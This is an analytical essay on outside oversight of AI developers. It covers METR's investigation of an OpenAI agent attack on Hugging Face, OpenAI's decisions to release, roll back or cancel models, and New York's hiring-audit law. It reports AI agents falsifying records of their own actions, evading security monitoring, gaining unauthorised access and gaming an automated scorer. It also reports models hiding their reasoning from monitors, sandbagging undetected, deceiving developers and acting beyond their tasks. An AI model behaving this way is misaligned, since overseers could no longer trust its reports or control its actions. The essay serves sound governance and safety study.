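The early gaps don't look like concealment, because OpenAI had assembled those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to bring up bad behaviour. Even so, a report based on them would have missed one of the most serious findings, that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions. The investigators learned this only on their third visit. They found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The falsifications they found were all small tests, but they could not exclude larger ones that were harder to spot. This possibility matters to anyone who supervises agents by reading such records.

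On August 3 the investigators had proposed that OpenAI share a much broader set of records. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because the rest would take a long time to reconstruct. It offered more records after the investigators warned in their second draft that the transcripts probably covered a minority of the relevant activity. The agreement let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, which seems to have given them some leverage, because readers would learn how many records were missing if OpenAI didn't supply them.

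The investigators still ran out of time. For example, they searched all the transcripts for agents evading security monitoring but could not read much of the resulting analysis. They also lost access to the records whenever they left the building. One passage describes an agent that agreed to sacrifice its own task to benefit the others, and the investigators could not go back to confirm that it had done so.

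### What OpenAI left out of scope

The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These are sensible limits for a study of that attack.

The investigation covered too short a period to study the underlying problem. OpenAI's staff had already told a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The dates kept the investigators from examining whether OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks or whether the agents went on to do something worse, which could have prevented a finding of either.

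The end date also weakened the findings about the agreed period. By July 19, agents had gained administrator control over the system that held their message board. OpenAI copied the messages a day later, so agents could in principle have altered or deleted some first. The investigators thought this unlikely, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts from those days.

Within these dates the investigators could answer seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, although it could have shifted some blame to the test's designers. They estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way,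 and an impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for ways to cheat.

The investigation's scope excluded the questions most likely to produce a finding against OpenAI. The investigators could not assess how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be effective. They also could not run the research model to see whether it would behave worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either.

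GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its cybersecurity filters during the test. Testing whether the filters would have stopped the attack was outside the investigation's scope, though the investigators thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. This gap bears directly on whether the model should stay in public use, because the incident is strong evidence against the public product if the filters would have failed, but weak evidence otherwise.

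OpenAI did publish some adverse findings about itself on the same day. According to Forlini, OpenAI made clear in its 37-page report that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, and conceded that early signals could have prompted a faster response. The outside investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so the public's information about OpenAI's supervision came from OpenAI itself.

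### Control over the text

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. Almost everything the investigators saw was non-public, so OpenAI could in principle have redacted nearly any finding.

OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had over 100, so they paraphrased the others. They also mark where OpenAI removed details of how some systems worked, the size of the agents' budgets, and some context about how the research model was trained and used. The context about the model matters most because training may explain the behaviour, though the investigators had already agreed not to study that question.

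The investigators state at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing "important to our conclusions". This is a useful safeguard because they would have had to change the statement if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important without a description that both sides accepted. But the statement covers only what the investigators saw and the questions they could answer, and readers have to trust their judgement of what was important.

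OpenAI commented on more than confidential details. After its feedback, the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Changes to emphasis and tone can make an adverse finding less prominent without altering any facts. It is reasonable for the tested party to check facts, and some of the edits may have made the report more accurate. Outsiders cannot tell whether other edits made it milder without seeing the earlier drafts.

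METR has worked under stricter rules in other reviews. Four developers let METR test internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. The developers could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. When Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks in 2025, METR (2025) reviewed the unredacted version and told readers that the redactions were justified on balance. METR could have criticised any redactions it found unjustified, which gives a developer some reason to keep them modest.

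### Was the investigation independent?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI object that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they compared the incident with plane crashes, where government investigators can compel evidence and tell the public what happened. No US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate OpenAI's incident this way, though California's later lawsuit over it may bring out more evidence.

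Other critics do not consider the report independent at all. OpenAI picked the investigators, the dates and the questions, supplied the records and the computing power, and could remove passages. If it disliked the result, it could decline to invite METR next time. These critics argue that METR's participation let OpenAI take credit for outside scrutiny while avoiding most of the risk, and that METR should have refused such narrow terms.

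The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had said explicitly that its review would be brief and would not be a comprehensive search for root causes. Refusing to do such a limited review might have embarrassed OpenAI into offering more, but it might equally have left the public with only the accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The investigators think the arrangement set an excellent precedent. OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still under way, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and made staff available at a busy time. The investigators had no legal obligation to keep the terms of the arrangement secret, and they published them. If outsiders treat a developer that allows an investigation as harshly as one that refuses, the next developer may refuse.

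The findings give this argument some support. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how to deceive the automated scorer. That is less flattering than the explanation in many press accounts, which described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, and OpenAI let the investigators publish it. The relationship also continued and expanded to safeguards, which had been out of scope in August. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities.

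But the terms are also part of the precedent, and another developer could cite them when it asks to choose the dates or comment on the tone. METR itself wants more than these terms provide. On July 28, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, it published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would need much deeper access.

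| Access in METR's proposal | Access in the August investigation |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the message board from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
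| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to find the cause | None, for the same reason |

The August investigation came closest to meeting the proposal when it came to transcripts and interviews, which show what happened. It fell furthest short on the access needed to find out why it happened and whether it would happen again, which is what a developer most needs to know when deciding whether to keep a related model in use.

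### The usual terms of testing before release

Most outside testing takes place before a model's release, under similar restrictions on the evaluator. The developer invites the testers and decides which versions of the model they receive. Access is usually short because the testing has to happen after the model is nearly finished and before it launches. Testers also sign confidentiality agreements.

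OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts. One requires testers to get written approval before publishing research. The company says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract defines confidential information broadly, including the testers' own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement.

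Such a clause is most restrictive before launch, when an adverse finding is easiest to act on. Another extract exempts results obtained from the public version of a model, so a tester may be able to repeat an experiment after launch and publish the new results. The exemption doesn't help with results that depend on a version without safeguards or on access to the model's private reasoning. METR had both kinds of access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

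For that test, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI seems to have used its power sparingly, but an evaluator with more damaging findings could not count on the same treatment.

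Evaluators disagree about accepting payment from developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in established industries. Apollo itself tests models for developers, but its argument is reasonable, because a field that relies on donations will have few evaluators, and a developer can more easily do without any one of them. However, a tester whose fee doesn't depend on the result still hopes for another contract.

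Readers could allow for these pressures if reports disclosed them, but many reports don't disclose them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on a literature review, interviews with people involved in AI evaluation and an analysis of governance frameworks to identify six kinds of context a report should give: who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what access they had, what protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the results. The researchers compared existing evaluation reports with this list and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and their level and type of access to the model.

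When a disclosure is missing, readers may be unable to tell a reassuring result from a well-supplied, independent evaluator apart from one by an evaluator who depended on the developer and saw very little, though the omission doesn't prove that a conflict exists. Staufer and colleagues also found that most regulations and frameworks gave little guidance on rigorous reporting. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has a similar gap. Its list of what a report should contain covers the claim, the tested system, the budget and the checks on validity, but not who paid the evaluators or who approved the text.

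The Hugging Face report discloses far more than this, so its weaknesses are easier to identify. Because METR refused payment, OpenAI could not threaten it with the loss of a fee. OpenAI could still have withheld the later transcripts, removed more of the text or chosen a different evaluator, and METR's donors could not have stopped it. The limits on scope probably kept the most information out of the report, since they ruled out questions about OpenAI's conduct before the investigators had seen any records.

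## OpenAI's decisions on GPT-4o, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Between April 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI rolled back a flawed update, removed an old model and then restored it, delayed a new model, and cancelled another. Some of the evidence against these models emerged before release and some after. Because the same developer made all these decisions, comparing them gives a rough test of whether a developer stops an unreleased model more readily than it withdraws one that people already use.

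### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year when OpenAI updated it on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

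The sycophancy came from how the model was trained. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's answers and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy.

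OpenAI had conflicting evidence before the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test of how a small number of users rated and used the new version. But some of the experienced staff who talk with each new model at length said that this one "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had liked it, and a week later said that was the wrong decision.

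The testers' warning had no formal standing. Tests for malicious use could block a launch, but OpenAI used its measures of deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so the testers could not quantify their impression.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly to win users' approval and then tested whether users approved, so a model that had learned to flatter people would pass because of the flattery. The expert testers' judgement didn't have this weakness, which was a reason to give it more weight.

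A company that held back every update whose tone bothered a few employees would release very little. But OpenAI could have spent a few days testing the update for sycophancy before deciding whether to launch it, and that might have settled the matter. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong with the new version. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Because the new version had been out for only days, few people could have come to depend on it, and OpenAI could restore the previous one without taking ChatGPT away from anyone.

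OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measure or a tester's judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to these promises, but the company still decides when such evidence is strong enough to act on.

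### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had grown attached to the older model and protested, and that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said these subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

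OpenAI already had reason to be wary of that warmth, having written in May that sycophancy could affect users' mental health and make them emotionally over-reliant. The restored model was not the April update, but *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* describes GPT-4o as still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy in 2026, and as the subject of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions among users. The claims in those lawsuits are allegations, and a user's decline after long conversations with a model doesn't prove that the model caused it.

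The protest is strong evidence that the sudden removal upset people but weak evidence that the model was safe for them. Someone who depends emotionally on a model has more reason than most to object when it disappears, so the protesters may have included some of the users at greatest risk. Warning users and removing the model gradually would have been kinder than removing it suddenly and safer than bringing it back with no end date.

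OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on January 29, 2026, and ended access for most ChatGPT users on February 13. Business customers could use the model in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With 800 million weekly users, that would be roughly 800,000 people. The share understates demand, because only paying subscribers had been able to choose the model since August. Some users tried to build their own replacements before the deadline, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

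OpenAI said it retired the model because newer models had a better personality and more ways to adjust it, and because most people had moved to them. It cited neither the lawsuits nor sycophancy. The retirement therefore shows that OpenAI will withdraw a popular model once few people use it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI withdrew this one because of an adverse finding.

Other companies can still build products on two 2024 versions of GPT-4o until January 14, 2027. Both versions predate the sycophantic update. OpenAI gave these companies three months' notice in October, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. GPT-4.1 has the same notice and shutdown dates, so the short notice probably doesn't reflect a concern specific to GPT-4o.

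### The delay and release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would slow the release of GPT-6 Astra, a more capable successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. It said Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets the precautions for each level of risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

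A model reaches the Critical level if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal. In tests run by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, which none of its earlier models had done.

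OpenAI had already stopped some training after the Hugging Face incident in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the barriers around the training systems. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28. It also extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

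The pause had real drawbacks, but OpenAI had several reasons for it. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse more requests and applied a stricter limit to accounts that looked risky. It also added a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions during tool use and can stop a task that appears unauthorised. OpenAI warned that these protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

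OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the results behind the release.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard or impossible hacking task, with production safeguards off | 56% of tests | None |

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

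One result was unfavorable to Astra. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

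OpenAI pointed out that these failures came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. The distinction is fair, but the two results aren't independent, because it is harder to tell when a model that can hide its reasoning is behaving well only because it is being tested. OpenAI's case for release relied first on good behaviour and second on monitoring, which its own tests had shown could fail.

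On September 28, 25 days after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the finding harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the result concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

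OpenAI and the institute tested the model in different situations, so both sets of results could be correct. A model may leave surrounding systems alone during a hacking exercise and still attack other people's software in another setting. OpenAI kept Astra on sale and, according to its *Changelog*, added a faster service for the model the next day.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day the institute's report came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, deceived more than earlier models, and was more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Gangwar (2026) adds in the headline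 of *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model accessed apps without permission.

In the published accounts, Jain gave these reasons without scores. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That wording suggests a narrow failure, but the reported behaviour sounds serious. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without scores, outsiders also cannot tell how much worse the model was than GPT-6 Astra, which remained available.

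The cancellation is consistent with the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o rollback to let deception block a launch. It came at a bad time for the company, the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson describes users promising to switch to Anthropic. He expected some people to dismiss the announcement as an attempt to make the technology sound powerful, but he noted that investors had been responding badly to news about unsafe models. OpenAI was about to sell shares, so a publicity stunt seems an unlikely explanation.

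OpenAI said it would use the cancelled version's base model, the product of the first and broadest stage of training, for future versions of GPT-6, so it lost one version and some time but kept much of its investment. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and on September 29 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for coding and professional work.

Jackson agrees with OpenAI's decision but objects that OpenAI was the one to make it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed the decision and asked for independent oversight of how companies reach such decisions. If OpenAI had judged the same results good enough, outsiders would have had little basis for disagreeing.

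### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to developers on July 9 and disclosed twelve days later that Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. It took no public step to withdraw or restrict the model. On August 6 it recommended Sol for products that other companies were building. A day later it included Sol in a programme for cybersecurity defenders, and on August 21 it cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by 33%. In mid-November Sol was still not on OpenAI's list of models due for retirement.

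By contrast, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the unreleased research model that had run most of the agents.

OpenAI did not publicly treat keeping Sol as a decision it had to defend, but its statements contain two reasons for it. In July it said that, to measure the models' full abilities, it had tested them without the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in the public product. On September 1 it added that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards then in use would have prevented the incident.

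If that is right, the incident exposed a flaw in how OpenAI ran its tests, and withdrawing the public version of Sol would have prevented little harm. But OpenAI did the retrospective testing itself, and the outside investigation excluded the question. The 56% result also shows that the model itself tended to attack surrounding systems, and not just during one week in July. The public was therefore depending on the filters and monitoring around the model. OpenAI could have strengthened its case by letting an outside evaluator rerun the July test with those safeguards on.

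### Does release make a model harder to stop?

Set side by side, the decisions mostly fit the hypothesis that it does.

| Model | Status when the evidence arrived | Evidence against it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Unreleased | Testers' unease | Launched it |
| GPT-4o update | Released for days | Sycophancy in use | Rolled it back |
| GPT-4o | Released for over a year | High sycophancy score, lawsuits | Kept it for subscribers until February 2026 |
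| Research model | Unreleased | Ran most of the Hugging Face agents | Deactivated it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Released | Ran some of the Hugging Face agents | Kept it and cut the price |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unreleased | Critical hacking ability | Delayed it, then released it with more safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released | Attacks in UK simulations | Kept it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unreleased | Deception, exceeding its task | Cancelled it |

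In 2026, OpenAI delayed or stopped all three unreleased models and left both released ones available. Other cases fit this pattern. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, although one incident involved the already released Mythos 5. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for more safety tests. Its head of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that the model "can't be deprecated", a reason that bears directly on the hypothesis, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

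The GPT-4o update is an exception both before and after release, since OpenAI launched it despite a warning and withdrew it within days. The warning was weak, and OpenAI had much clearer evidence after launch. The update was also easy to roll back because a nearly identical version was ready. This suggests that release matters mainly because people come to depend on a model over time and because the developer may have no equally good replacement.

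It can be reasonable to treat released and unreleased models differently. In the earlier calculation, withdrawing a model cost 100, and the chance that the flaw was real had to reach 10% to justify withdrawal for society and 50% for the developer. Suppose that stopping the same model before release costs only 20, because nobody uses it yet. Society's threshold falls to 2% and the developer's to 10%, so both should stop an unreleased model on weaker evidence. After release, the range in which they disagree grows from 8 percentage points to 40. A moderately strong finding is therefore much more likely to put the developer's interest in conflict with the public's if it arrives after release.

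Other explanations may account for some of the pattern. GPT-6.1 Astra may simply have been a poor product, though probably not a weak model, since Gangwar reports that OpenAI expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Customers who leave an agent to work alone don't want one that misreports what it did or opens apps they never approved. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel it, and the cancellation doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked and that had problems only in safety tests. GPT-4o was closer to that case, and OpenAI brought it back.

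A model is also easier to stop when a successor is on the way. This helps explain why OpenAI retired GPT-4o and, since it could reuse the base model, why it ended GPT-6.1 Astra. It explains less about why OpenAI kept selling Sol. In July, Astra's delay left Sol as OpenAI's best public model, but GPT-5.5 could have filled the gap for many customers. Sol also stayed on sale after Astra arrived in September.

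Public scrutiny was intense by late September. Two days before news of the cancellation, Axios had reported that AI companies were examining tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents. This scrutiny could explain why OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6.1 Astra than it had been with GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before, but it doesn't easily explain why OpenAI kept Sol, which the press had linked by name to the best-known incident of the year.

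The type and strength of the evidence differed as well. The research model was more capable than Sol and responsible for much more of the attack, so OpenAI had better grounds for shutting it down. Filters can block many hacking requests, as OpenAI argued for GPT-6 Astra, but they work poorly against a model that deceives its user. This difference doesn't justify treating GPT-6.1 Astra more strictly than GPT-6 Astra, because the UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra deceived people too.

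Eight decisions are too few to separate all these causes, and the ones the public knows about may not be representative. A developer has more reason to publicise a model it stopped than a warning it overruled before launch. Outsiders know about the GPT-4o testers only because the launch went wrong and OpenAI explained why. OpenAI may therefore have been less cautious before release than the table suggests. Its actions after release are easier to check, and it has acted fastest when it had a replacement ready.

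### The call to recall internet-connected agents

Some critics want the government to take the decision away from developers. On October 10, 2026, the day after reports of unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus called on the White House to impose a temporary recall of open-ended AI agents with internet access. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, compares the agents to cars with defective brakes and argues that they should come off the market until the companies can fix them.

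Marcus had asked for less in August. He told the PBS NewsHour then that companies should have to follow evolving best practices and face criminal liability if they ignored them and caused harm. He took a stricter position after similar incidents at a second company convinced him that the problem lay in the current generation of agents. He also quotes David Robinson, who had recently left the industry and said that its internal controls fell far short of what people expect of a nuclear power plant.

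Marcus's argument is strongest on who should carry the burden of proof. Developers say their safeguards would prevent in public use what happened in their tests, but they have mostly checked this themselves. Carmakers cannot keep selling a car with unreliable brakes just because they say it is safe. Under Marcus's proposal, the same models could still answer questions as chatbots, so in many products a recall would switch off only some abilities, not the whole service.

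The comparison with brakes is weaker in other ways. A carmaker usually knows which part is faulty and how to replace it, and the recall ends once the part has been replaced. Nobody knows how to make an agent reliably stay within its instructions, and Marcus names no test that an agent would have to pass to return to use. Without such a test, a temporary recall could last for years.

Recalling agents from public use would also not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own testing. Stricter rules for such testing might have prevented it. Marcus himself writes in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most of the incidents reported in September were not known to have caused harm in the real world, though he reasonably asks about the rest.

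A recall of American agents would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face said it had to use an open-source Chinese model to respond to the attack because Anthropic's models refused to help (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). A recall could put many more defenders in that position, while attackers kept whatever they had already downloaded. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer. A recall could not reach copies of OpenClaw that use an open-weight model.

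These objections are stronger against a general recall than against limits on what agents may do unsupervised. A government could require an agent to get a person's approval before it logs in to an outside account, changes someone else's website or publishes code. When its monitor flags a task, OpenAI already asks ChatGPT users to review the action before the agent continues. That protects people only if the monitor detects the action, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. A rule requiring approval for every action of a given kind would not depend on the monitor, but it would interrupt users much more often.

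## Auditors chosen by the audited: New York's law on hiring software

No law required OpenAI to invite outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack. New York City does require outside audits of software that employers use to sort job applicants, but it lets each employer choose its own auditor. An auditor is an evaluator who checks a product or company against a stated standard and reports the result. The city has enforced this law since 2023, so researchers have been able to count and read the audits and interview the auditors.

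### What the law requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to assess people for a job or promotion, but only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. A score that a recruiter weighs equally with an interview and a reference falls outside the law.

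An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex and race within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains it in a guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The department keeps no list of approved auditors. Auditors don't count as independent if they work for the employer or the software vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since the employer normally hires the auditor.

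The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the date, the source of the data and the results for each group. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before it uses the tool. Employers that skip these steps risk fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the law requires no action after a bad result, so an employer can publish evidence of bias and keep using the tool, unless another anti-discrimination law forbids it.

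The employer also decides whether the law covers its tool. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the output. For this reason, civil-society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test when it was drafting its rules. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the city did. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work*. Those who knew how the law was drafted said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

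### The impact ratio

Each audit must report impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate, the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
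| Men | 300 | 90 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Women | 200 | 54 | 27% | 0.9 |

The women's ratio is 27% divided by 30%, or 0.9. If only 42 women had advanced, it would have been 0.7. US agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection process may be discriminatory. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

Suppose another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. The auditor reports how many there were but leaves them out of the ratio. If all 100 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 54 out of 300, or 18%, and the ratio 0.6. If all 100 were women who advanced, the ratio would be about 1.7. Neither extreme is likely, but the published figure of 0.9 is reliable only if the excluded applicants resemble the others.

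Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) made this calculation for real audits in *Auditing the Audits*. Of the 116 audits they collected, published in 44 reports by early November 2024, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, which is more plausible, the share was 28%.

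### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a determined job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to jobs in shops or warehouses.

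These figures don't necessarily show mass evasion. An employer with nothing on its website may not use such a tool, or may have correctly decided that its tool is exempt. It may have emailed its notices or posted its audit where the students didn't look. Less innocently, it may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that complied but not the violations, because they don't know which employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

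The audits that employers did publish had surprisingly good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, and possibly most, break the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then didn't post the results. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

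Employers have a good reason to keep such results private. An employer that skips the audits faces fines of at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could help federal regulators or rejected applicants bring a lawsuit that costs much more. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to break the city's law. The developer in the earlier calculation had a similar reason to avoid a test whose result would force a withdrawal.

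In the larger collection, however, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because the 13 distinct reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ones could have been spread across most of the reports. Low ratios can also occur by chance when a group is small. Still, employers published these audits even though the low ratios could hurt them in court.

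### How the city enforced the law

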